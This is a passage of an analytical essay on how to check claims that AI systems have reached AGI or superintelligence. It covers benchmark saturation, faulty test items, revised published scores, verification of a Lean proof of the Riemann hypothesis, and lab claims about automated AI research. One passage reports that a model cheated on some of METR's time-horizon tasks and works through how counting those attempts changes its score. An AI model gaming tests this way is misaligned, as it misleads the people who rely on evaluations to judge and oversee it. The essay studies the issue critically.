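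Partial credit makes the scores even harder to interpret. OpenAI labels its OSWorld figure a partial score, and it reported a later model's results on Agents' Last Exam using a partial-credit measure. A system could earn 60% on such a measure by doing 60% of every assignment and finishing none. An employer would then have to pay someone to finish every assignment, and would save less than one might expect from the score.

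The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, avoids this problem. It uses whole projects that freelancers had been paid to do, in fields such as design, architecture and video, and measures whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's version. The best system at publication met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. That result is too old to be evidence about Astra, but it does show how much lower scores can be when a test requires a finished project, since GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% on GDPval's well-specified tasks two months later.

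All these tests cover work done on computers, which leaves out a large part of the economy. A system could pass every one without being able to look after a patient or fix a roof. The tests also tend to start after someone has defined the task, whereas a consultant may spend a week finding out what a client needs, and then deal with a colleague who disagrees and a budget that changes halfway through. OpenAI says GDPval v2, its newer internal version, covers longer workflows from real projects, but outsiders can't run it.

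### How tests stop being informative

A test is saturated when the best systems score so close to 100% that their scores no longer show which is better. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation. At its release in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. Astra later scored 97.6% on a corrected version, and Epoch AI declared the set saturated the same month. A system much better at mathematics than Astra could score at most 2.4 percentage points higher. Astra's score is still good evidence that it can solve hard problems with known answers, but that is a different kind of evidence from proving new theorems.

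Faulty tasks are a bigger problem because a reader can't see them in the score. SWE-bench Verified gives a model 500 real problems from software projects and runs tests on its solutions. GPT-5.2 scored 80% on it in December 2025. Two months later, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. Those problems, about 82 in all, make up 16% of the whole set, so a model could lose up to 16 points for correct work. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores. Because these errors can push scores in either direction, a difference of a few points between two models is very weak evidence that one is better.

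In June 2026, Epoch AI also corrected FrontierMath, addressing errors in 42% of all the benchmark's problems and leaving 43 problems in Tier 4. Scores from before the correction are not comparable with Astra's.

Some tests also run out of difficult tasks. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The length of a task is the time a skilled human would need to do it. METR regards estimates above 16 hours as unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the attempts in which the model had cheated.

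Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length. It succeeds honestly in four, cheats in three and fails in three. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 40%. If we exclude the attempts where it cheated, the rate is four out of seven, or 57%. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70%. Only the first rate is below the 50% threshold, so how we count cheating determines whether the model's time horizon reaches that length. For a claim about useful work, cheating should count as failure, because an employer who asks for a working program has no use for one that only appears to work in the test.

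Published scores can change too. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compares archived copies of OpenAI's launch page. Astra's hallucination rate, which measures how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% within hours and then back to 4.2%. The FrontierMath score for Claude Fable 5.1, a rival from Anthropic, fell from 87.8% to 78%, rose to 83% the next day, and has since returned to 87.8%. On a set of 43 problems, the drop to 78% is a difference of about four problems.

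OpenAI told Forlini that scores on most tests vary by a few points from run to run, and that it had corrected the numbers to give its best estimates. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning a test under different conditions to get the highest score. They also complained that OpenAI's technical document omits the number of items in the hallucination test.

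One of the changes has a fairly innocent explanation. A draft that OpenAI sent to reporters gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, which is ARC Prize's result at maximum effort. The published page gave 99.9%, the result at high effort. OpenAI may simply have switched to the higher score, and its page says that each score is the highest at any effort. But the best of six runs is partly luck, and a user who picks one setting should expect a slightly lower score.

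Anyone who quotes a score should save a copy of the page where it appears and note the model version, effort setting, harness and date.

### Does Astra meet anyone's definition?

The evidence is weakest for the Charter's definition. Brockman's best argument is that Astra can operate ordinary software through the screen. Earlier agents needed programmers to write a connector for each program, so a model that works without connectors can attempt far more kinds of office work. But OpenAI published no comparison of Astra with workers, and if the Charter's definition includes physical work, Astra is far from meeting it.

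ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra's performance on the games supports a small part of the claim that it meets this definition. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of AGI, the ability to adapt to new problems. He said he would be "amazed" if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities, and he was confident that people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

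Walsh is probably right about the eight-year-old, but his standard is that a system must match *all* human abilities. Under a definition that requires only most of them, a few failures at tasks a child can do wouldn't refute a claim of AGI.

Astra is most likely to count as AGI under the definition from Genewein and colleagues, which is a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Astra solved research-level mathematics problems and correctly answered 96% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond, neither of which the median adult can do. It also learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the median person who finished them. Forrester similarly argues that AGI has arrived but is barely competent.

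The main weakness in that case is the choice of tests. OpenAI's 40 scores mostly cover code, science, office work and security, with almost nothing on social understanding or on learning a job over several months. Burnell and colleagues found similar gaps in existing benchmarks. Astra probably beats the median person at most of what the public tests measure, but nobody has shown that those tests cover most cognitive tasks.

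Memory is likely to be the main obstacle to calling Astra AGI under the ten-ability definition from Hendrycks and colleagues. OpenAI says an experimental feature in Codex, its programming tool, lets Astra keep notes and search its earlier work, but Hendrycks and colleagues would probably regard this as a workaround. The two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses raise the same problem because they differ in how much memory the software supplies.

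Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, argues that no definition is stable enough to judge Astra against. She asks which humans "generally smarter than humans" refers to, at what, and with which tools. Her questions are a strong objection to Brockman's remark, but a weaker one to a claim that answers them and that other people can check, such as "Astra needs fewer moves than the median finisher on 96% of levels, with its own reasoning preserved."

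The claim that AGI arrived with Astra in particular also has a problem. Astra made a big jump on ARC-AGI-3 and on several science and cybersecurity tests. But on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a broader measure that combines many tests, OpenAI's own tables give it 61.2, about level with its predecessor Sol (60.9) and behind a competitor, Fable 5.1 (65.7). If Astra was AGI in September, it is hard to see why Fable 5.1 wasn't.

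### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, on 17 November 2026. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, at less than a third of the cost, and 6.2 points higher on OpenAI's internal GDPval v2. If GPT-6 Astra's September score still stands, the new model gets about 64.5% on Agents' Last Exam. These are steady gains in the kind of work the Charter is about, but they compare one model with another, so they don't show that either outperforms people.

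OpenAI also claims a 5.5-point lead over Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 on the same test. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that Astra's score covers all 122 tasks, while Fable's covers 113, because the leaderboard left out nine on which a substitute model had replaced Fable. The real gap could be larger or smaller, depending on how hard those nine were.

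Fable is still ahead on the broader index. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表* (2026) gives Fable 5.2 65 points on version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis index, GPT-6.2 Astra 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 60. (Artificial Analysis has changed the index since September, so the new scores aren't comparable with the old ones.)

The release also included a more useful figure. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra correctly answered 62.5% of the questions in AA-AnalystAgent, a test based on real spreadsheets and reports, on all five of its attempts. A model with a 91% chance of answering each question correctly would get about the same result, because 0.91⁵ is roughly 0.62. A model that always answered some questions correctly and usually failed the rest could also get this result. An employer could use the second model by giving people the questions it fails. With the first, someone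 would have to check every answer, so it would hardly be "highly autonomous".

*OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), from the Russian-language technology site InfoCity, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first public model rated High for AI self-improvement under the company's safety policy. Like the cyber rating, this rating doesn't measure generality.

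## Checking a claim of superintelligence by its results

On 22 November 2026, Elon Musk wrote on X that undeniable superintelligence had arrived. He also welcomed people to the singularity, a hypothetical period in which AI far surpasses humans and speeds up technological change. He was replying to a post about the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem in mathematics. Two days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced that he and Claude had found a proof. Musk did not name the system he meant or give specific evidence (El Cronista, 2026). The proof is the obvious candidate for that evidence, and outsiders can check it.

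### What Musk, LeCun and Wang meant

Musk didn't define superintelligence either. On 21 November he called the proof "yet another mind-blowing thing achieved by super intelligence", in a post that ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces. The US government has used "Super Intelligence" as its name for AI in general since September, so he may have meant only that an AI system helped. He can't have been using the word in that sense in his post of 22 November, because AI in general arrived decades ago. If he meant that a machine can beat the best people at one thing, superintelligence had arrived by 1997, when a computer beat the world chess champion. If he meant the usual definition, which covers virtually every field, the proof is evidence about only one of those fields.

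Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who has long doubted that language models will reach human-level intelligence, replied a few hours later. He said that we still don't have level 5 self-driving cars, which can drive in all conditions without human help, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, and that robots can't match an eight-year-old. LeCun was assuming a definition that covers physical skills and perhaps the speed of learning too. Bostrom's definition is about intellect, so whether driving counts is debatable. But LeCun's examples are stronger evidence than an isolated failure would be, because they represent the large class of work that people do with their hands and eyes.

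Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, made a weaker claim. The passages of his essay quoted in Raj (2026), *Superintelligence is arriving*, are a forecast, although the title suggests that the event is under way. Wang writes that models can't yet "greatly surpass humanity in every field" because they lack "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation", not intelligence. So his definition is as demanding as Bostrom's, and he accepts that today's models don't meet it.

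Wang also argues that AI research is less intellectually demanding than the Riemann hypothesis, so models will clearly be intelligent enough to automate it. This assumes that difficulty is a single scale, and that a system able to do the hardest task can do all the easier ones. LeCun's example is evidence against this, because almost any adult can learn to drive and almost nobody can do research in number theory, yet AI succeeded at number theory first. Wang could reply that self-driving cars lack only know-how and experimentation. But know-how is much of what separates an expert from a clever beginner, so a system without it doesn't exceed the experts.

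### Checking an answer that nobody could have found

Multiplying 83 by 97 to get 8,051 is much faster than starting from 8,051 and finding the two factors, and the gap grows quickly as the numbers get larger. In September 2026 Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, used Claude to help factor RSA-896, a 270-digit number that had been a public challenge for decades. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that the run used up to 2,048 idle graphics chips for ten days. A laptop can multiply the factors and confirm the answer in a fraction of a second.

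This is why people can check some results that they could never have produced. Multiplying the factors proves that they are right, but it doesn't show how anyone found them. Bauschard describes the RSA-896 run as engineering effort rather than a new mathematical method, because Claude had adapted old factoring software to run on modern chips.

Results differ a good deal in how easily outsiders can check them.

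| Kind of result | Examples | How an outsider can check it | How the check can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable step by step | Formal proofs | Run a proof checker | The formal statement may not match the famous problem |
| Checkable by outcome | Experiments, forecasts | Repeat the experiment, or wait for the date | The success may be luck, or one of many attempts |
| Open only to expert judgement | Strategy, policy | Ask experts who don't know which work is the AI's | Experts may prefer the more persuasive answer |

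A formal proof is the strongest of the three as evidence that a result is correct, but formal proofs exist only in mathematics and related fields such as software verification. A lab could publish many of them without showing what its system can do in medicine or law.

Experiments and forecasts cover far more fields, but good results can come from luck. Suppose a system answers ten yes-or-no questions about next year's events, each as uncertain as a coin toss. The chance of getting all ten right by guessing is 1 in 1,024. If a company runs 1,000 versions of the system, the chance that at least one guesses all ten correctly is about 62%. The company should therefore choose one system and register all its forecasts in advance.

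Expert judgement is the weakest support for a claim of superintelligence. If an AI system advises a government to join an alliance, nobody can rerun history without the alliance to see whether the advice was right. Bauschard mentions a historian who used an OpenAI model to name the likely artist of an anonymous sketchbook from 1808. Other historians can judge whether the style fits, but they may never know for sure. If somebody later finds a letter in which the artist describes the sketchbook, historians can check the attribution against the letter instead of relying on their judgement of the style.

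Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, who works at Stanford and OpenAI, wrote an 83-page paper on quantum gravity with GPT-6 Astra. The paper proposes a way to reconcile Einstein's theory of gravity with quantum mechanics in a universe without matter. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes it as unverified and contested. Other physicists can check the algebra now, but no experiment is likely to test the theory soon. For now, the paper adds little support for a claim of superintelligence, though it may turn out to be right.

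### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. There are 78,498 primes below one million. A standard formula, the logarithmic integral, gives about 78,628, about 130 too many. If the hypothesis is true, the error at one million can't be more than about 550. For any larger number *x*, it can't be more than √*x* × ln *x* ÷ (8π).

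Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 in terms of the zeta function. When *s* is greater than 1, this function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend it to every complex number except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are called the trivial zeros. The hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of ½.

On 20 November Alpöge posted a four-page note and a library of Lean code, but no paper. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that volunteers counted 175,187 files in the library, with about 17 million lines and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. These lead to five main theorems. One is the Riemann hypothesis, and the other four extend it to Dirichlet L-functions, which describe the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, …. Alpöge calls this extension the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, though mathematicians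 often use that name for a broader family of functions that his proof doesn't cover.

About a week before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had posted four questions to ask about any Lean proof. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, matches them to the checks that followed:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Members of the Lean community read the definitions by hand and concluded that it does.
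2. Does the code compile? The volunteers compiled the whole archive without errors, and did so again on a machine with no network connection.
3. Does the code prove the stated theorem? Two separate comparison tools confirmed that it does. The code depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, and it contains no "sorry", the word that marks a missing step in Lean.
4. Does the proof rely on a bug in the kernel, the small part of Lean that checks each step? Four kernels that programmers had written independently also accepted it, and two of those come with a formal argument that they can't accept a false proof.

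The fourth check matters because Lean has had bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to appear in another version written in a different programming language. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the volunteers also ran checks on an inert copy of the proof, in case the original files contained malicious code.

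### Does the formal statement match the conjecture?

A proof checker can't answer Buzzard's first question. Suppose somebody publishes a Lean file titled "Every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes", a famous open problem, but mistakenly writes "two whole numbers" instead of "two primes" in the theorem itself. Lean would accept a short proof of that theorem, and the famous problem would still be unsolved. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes writing the statement in Lean as a translation that a person has to read.

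The Riemann hypothesis had been translated into Lean long before the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025), published in July 2025, sixteen months before Alpöge's announcement, describes the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's community library. The American Institute of Mathematics had also used Mathlib's statement in a formal list of problems, with "sorry" in place of a proof. The volunteers found that Alpöge's copies of the Mathlib files were identical to the official ones, so he had not changed the definition to make the hypothesis easier to prove.

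Another check used Robin's inequality, a statement about whole numbers that is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. It says that for any *n* above 5,040, the divisors of *n* add up to less than 1.781 × *n* × ln(ln *n*) (the constant 1.781 is rounded). For instance, the divisors of 10,080 add up to 39,312, just under the limit of about 39,878. The volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with an earlier formal argument to derive Robin's inequality for every such *n*. This probably wouldn't have worked if the formal version of the hypothesis had been weaker than the real one.

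Other recent proofs have less support on this point. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a Lean proof of a 1979 conjecture about two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's paper, which Claude wrote, says that the match between its formal statements and the informal claims "was judged only by AI readers". Until people have read those statements, the VP and VNP proofs are weaker evidence than the Riemann proof, no matter how many kernels accept them.

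### The status of the proof

Press reports disagree about whether anyone has verified the proof, mainly because they date from different days and use different standards. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* called it unverified on 20 November, while the first checks were still running. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* predicted that checking would take weeks, but it took one day. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the statement and the proof were correct. The Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the certification.

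A few slow checks had not finished on 22 November, including the last stages of a comparison run that Buzzard was waiting for. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions they had produced with Claude. The more readable one has about 300,000 lines and the compact one about 76,000, less than half a percent of the original. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the compact version on 26 November and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also got favourable results.

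Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that by 30 November nobody had documented a serious error in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Very little doubt remains about the logic, because a flawed proof would have passed only if several independent proof-checking kernels all shared a mistake that favoured it.

Official recognition and a full understanding of the proof will take longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as open on 27 November. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians, so it could not yet have recognised a proof from November. Mathematicians also don't fully understand the argument. Rubinstein has explained the core of it in 15 steps, and other people have produced expositions of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, but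 AI systems did much of the writing and nobody has independently reviewed them in full.

Alpöge's note gave the length of a written version of the proof as 250,000 pages, but on 23 November he said this had been a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the true length at 60,000 pages. Neither number affects whether the proof is valid, because people checked the code rather than a written version.

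On 29 November, a group called Axiom Math announced a formal extension, built on the same method, to a wider family of zeta functions. A check the next day confirmed that the code compiles, but the code relies on three extra axioms, each meant to restate a published theorem. Somebody still has to confirm that the axioms match those theorems, so the extension is not yet as well verified as Alpöge's five theorems.

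### How much of the proof was Claude's work?

Lean can confirm that a proof is valid but not who thought of it. The main evidence for that is Alpöge's note, which thezvi quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge says that he chose the direction, combining two quite different ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, and that he guided Claude to the right comparable situation for the full problem. After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

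He gives one example in detail. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov proved a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics, using a method that relies on how many times a polynomial vanishes at a point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this, so the proof uses a chain of transformations called theta lifts instead. Claude proposed making the chain √*X* steps long for a sum of length *X*. Maier also credits Claude with the idea of the chain, but Alpöge writes in the note that earlier ideas "led us" to examine chains, and he attributes only the length to Claude. A reader who relied on a summary could easily give Claude too much or too little credit.

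Alpöge also admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his description of them "might make zero sense". This is good evidence that Claude did a large share of the technical work, since mathematicians rarely volunteer that they can't explain their own proofs. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell University, compared Alpöge and Claude to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse" in a news report that Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reproduces.

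Alpöge works for Anthropic, which sells Claude, and he announced the proof a day after the company's stock market debut. He says a cynical reading of the timing is false. The timing has no bearing on the proof, which strangers have verified, but no one has independently checked his account of who did what.

Claude's earlier attempt is some evidence that the human guidance mattered. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude had failed to settle the hypothesis when asked, but had produced a new partial result, an improved bound on how many zeros lie on Riemann's line. Three months later Claude and Alpöge had the whole proof. The success could be due to a better model or to Alpöge's direction, and is probably due to both. Testing the November model on problems of similar difficulty, both alone and with several number theorists, could separate the two effects.

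The distinction matters for Musk's claim because definitions of superintelligence describe what an AI system can do by itself, not what a mathematician can do with its help. Genewein and colleagues, for example, compare the system itself with tens of thousands of experts.

The proof may also be closer to human ability than 167 years of failure suggest. Many leading mathematicians spent little time on the problem because they saw no way to approach it. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, a 940-page draft of another proof appeared. It was by Alessandro Maria Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome who had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI. His former adviser, Brian Conrad of Stanford, called it credible and without major gaps. But readers who used AI models to check it reported problems within hours, and Masullo says it isn't fit for submission. If he can repair it, he will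 have shown that one person could prove the hypothesis unaided. Alpöge and Claude would then have done something a human could do, but about 100 times faster, since Alpöge's note dates their work from 6 October to 16 November.

### OpenAI's manuscripts and the enzyme dispute

OpenAI's mathematics is better evidence than Alpöge's work with Claude of what a model can do with little help. On 6 October 2026 the company published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, 2026). Most of the results came from a single prompt, according to Torres's summary of a Quanta Magazine article, whereas Alpöge worked with Claude repeatedly over months.

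But only some of the manuscripts have Lean proofs, and OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors. If 400 of the 722 had formal proofs and 5% of the other 322 had a fatal mistake, about 16 would be wrong, and readers would have no easy way to know which. Sources also disagree on the number of results. Quanta counts 377, while *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) gives 706. Anyone who cites a total should say whether it counts manuscripts, separate theorems or theorems with a formal proof. It would also help to know how many problems the model tried, because 377 successes in 400 attempts would be far more impressive than 377 in 40,000.

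Some of OpenAI's results have held up when people checked them. In October it released a proof about how many steps it takes to multiply two large square tables of numbers, an operation that AI models perform constantly. For tables with *n* rows, the number of steps grows roughly as *n* to some power. The best known upper limit on that power had been about 2.37, and OpenAI's proof lowered it to 2.25. Bauschard reports that independent mathematicians have since written up the argument and extended it. Checking by people is slower than running a kernel, but it also shows that people can understand the proof and build on it.

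OpenAI also announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a step towards proving the full Riemann hypothesis. In the Hindustan Times article *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, said the proof uses many things "that people had toyed with", but he still called it a colossal shock. A machine can evidently achieve something extraordinary by combining familiar ideas that people had not put together.

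On 23 September, Reuters reported that Anthropic said Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system. An enzyme is a molecule, usually a protein, that speeds up a chemical reaction, so other laboratories can check the result by making the enzyme and seeing whether the reaction speeds up. If it does, that would show that the enzyme works, but not that Claude helped to discover it.

A research group in Copenhagen disputes the credit for the discovery. *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (New York Times, 2026) reports that the group had studied the system for four years and says it shared its findings with Claude. If Claude's work started from those findings, the discovery is much weaker evidence of what Claude can do without people. Dated laboratory notebooks and the full record of the conversations could settle who knew what and when, which repeating the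 experiment can't do.

The same difficulty arose with the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium problem about these equations on the same day that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published related results. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that both projects used Lean. Using Lean helps establish what each side proved, but not whose ideas came first.

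### From one result to "virtually every field"

The Riemann proof is one result in one field. To test a claim about virtually every field, we could choose 20 fields, such as law, chemistry, teaching and military planning, and blindly compare the system's work with that of leading experts in each, much as GDPval does with professionals. If the system is no better than the experts, it should win about half the time.

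Suppose its true win rate is 60%. A short test could easily miss this, because a system that is only as good as the experts wins six or more out of ten comparisons 38% of the time. Statisticians usually want at most a 5% chance of seeing a difference where there is none, and at least an 80% chance of detecting one that exists. The number of comparisons this takes is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4))² ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 194

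The system would have to win at least 111 of the 194. For 20 fields, the total is 20 × 194 = 3,880 comparisons.

Even that isn't enough if the system has to pass in every field. With an 80% chance of passing each one, its chance of passing all 20 is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. To raise that chance to 80%, the test would need about 440 comparisons in each field, or nearly 9,000 in total.

A superintelligence should be much easier to detect than a system that wins 60% of comparisons, because it should win far more often. A system that wins 90% of the time would usually win at least ten out of 12 comparisons, which is significant at the 5% level. Testing it in twenty fields would then take only 240 comparisons. Cost is therefore a poor excuse for not testing a claimed superintelligence, though it is more reasonable when a lab claims only a slight advantage over experts.

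A win rate doesn't measure reliability. A system that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of completing 300 tasks without a failure. So if a system completes 300 tasks without failing, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 1%. A hospital that used it for 10,000 tasks a year could still see up to about 100 failures. This limit applies only to the kind of task tested, so a test in mathematics doesn't establish the failure rate in nursing.

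Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of AI safety, made a more serious argument that the Riemann proof is evidence about what AI can do in other fields. He wrote after the announcement that the methods behind it should generalise to anything "you can definitely test", including the improvement of AI itself. He also argued that people had for decades named this problem as a warning sign. That partly answers the worry about selection, because Anthropic couldn't simply pick whichever famous problem turned out to be easy for machines.

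The result was a surprise. Williams reports that skilled forecasters had given a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of this one might come in 2050. This is a good reason to expect faster progress in mathematics than experts predicted. Williams is less sure about progress in other areas, because models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

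If Yudkowsky is right about why the methods work, developers will find it easiest to make AI superhuman in fields where a computer can check the answers. The results that outsiders can most easily verify will then come from the fields where AI is strongest, and will overstate its ability in other fields. Anyone testing a claim about "virtually every field" should therefore start with the fields where answers are hard to check.

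As of November 2026, Musk's claim is unproven. A mathematician and an AI system produced an extraordinary result in number theory, but nobody has published comparisons with leading experts across even 20 fields. LeCun's examples suggest that the claim would fail outright if the definition of superintelligence included physical work. If the definition covers only intellectual work, the question is more open, but the claim still goes far beyond what the proof shows.

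### Can lesser minds recognise a greater one?

Some people object that no such test could work because a superintelligence would be too far above us for us to judge. Just as a dog can't tell a good physicist from a bad one, we might be unable to tell a superintelligence from a system that only sounds like one.

The Riemann proof is a counterexample to the general version of this argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it was correct when nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end. Similarly, a beginner watching chess can see who wins the game without understanding why a grandmaster's move is good.

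The argument is much stronger for work that only experts can judge. Suppose the AI system's legal advice is better than the best lawyer's 90% of the time, but the judges recognise the better advice only 70% of the time. The system will win 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of the comparisons, and a tester will need about 75 comparisons, instead of about a dozen, to detect its advantage. If the judges can't tell which advice is better, the system will win 50% of the comparisons however good it is. Judges may also be biased. If they prefer confident writing, a system that writes confidently could win 66% of the time with advice that is no better than the lawyer's.

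Testers can reduce this problem by turning judgements into predictions. For example, they could ask an AI system and leading economists to predict rents and vacancies in two years under the housing policies that 50 cities have already chosen, rather than ask economists whether the system's plan for a city's housing is wise. Anybody could then compare the predictions with the actual figures. A system that understands housing far better than any economist should at least predict rents better. Better predictions wouldn't show that the system has good aims, or that its plan would work in a city that tries something new.

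People can also only set problems they can state. They could recognise a proof of the Riemann hypothesis because Riemann wrote the hypothesis down in 1859. A superintelligence might be at its best on questions nobody has thought of, in which case tests of this kind would underestimate it. That is a reason to be careful about saying how far a system surpasses us, or denying that it does. It doesn't support announcing that superintelligence has arrived, because anyone who says so is claiming to have recognised it.

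## Checking claims that rest on evidence inside the lab

Claims about AI R&D automation, the share of AI research and engineering that AI systems do themselves, depend on counts such as how often OpenAI's researchers have to correct their AI agents. Nobody outside OpenAI can make that count, whereas anyone can run a proof checker on a published proof. These claims bear on superintelligence because Good's "intelligence explosion" starts with machines that design AI systems better than people do. Labs call full automation recursive self-improvement, meaning an AI system builds its own successor without human help.

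Benchmark scores can't settle claims about automation inside a company, because they measure what a model does on a set of tasks. They don't show things like who chose an experiment or how long it would have taken without AI. In June 2026, Anthropic argued in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside the companies.

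Outsiders also can't test a model they don't have access to. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased Anthropic models, known only by codenames, that finished training between July and October 2026. If Anthropic says those models have sped up progress, a tester with the public version of Claude can't confirm or refute the claim.

Outsiders are left with whatever evidence the labs choose to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". If a lab tracks 20 measures of automation and publishes only the five that rose fastest, it hasn't lied, but its readers will probably overestimate the change.

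### OpenAI's "automated research intern"

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern, meeting a deadline that Sam Altman had set in October 2025. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition has no required success rate, so a system that "can carry out" such tasks might succeed nine times in ten or one time in ten. It also sets no limit on how much help the system can get "under human direction".

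OpenAI's most quoted figure is that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, whatever the agent achieves. An agent that spends eight hours failing to fix a bug adds as much to the total as one that fixes it, and four agents working on the same bug add four times as much. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly treats the figure as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not of how many researchers they could replace. The median researcher also used more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, which shows that researchers find agents worth running but not how much useful work the agents did.

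Success rates test the claim more directly. OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The intern is supposed to manage some tasks of a few days, and OpenAI says agents need more steering as tasks become more complex.

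The published figure counts "one or more interventions" and doesn't distinguish a one-line reminder from a complete change of plan. It doesn't refute OpenAI's claim, since a human intern needs correcting too, but it does show that "automated" describes only the agent's part of the task.

OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could change the success rate a lot. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, and the classifier labels 40 as successes, 20 as failures and 40 as uncertain. The published success rate would be 40 out of 60, or 67%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%, depending on how many of the uncertain tasks succeeded. To check OpenAI's figures, an outsider would need a random sample of the sessions, including the uncertain ones, and people to grade them.

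OpenAI is fairly open about these limits. It notes that experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but that its computing power had also grown. It doesn't expect the overall pace of research to rise as fast as these counts. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still choose the research priorities. The claim is believable partly because the definition is easy to meet.

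### Anthropic's 26%

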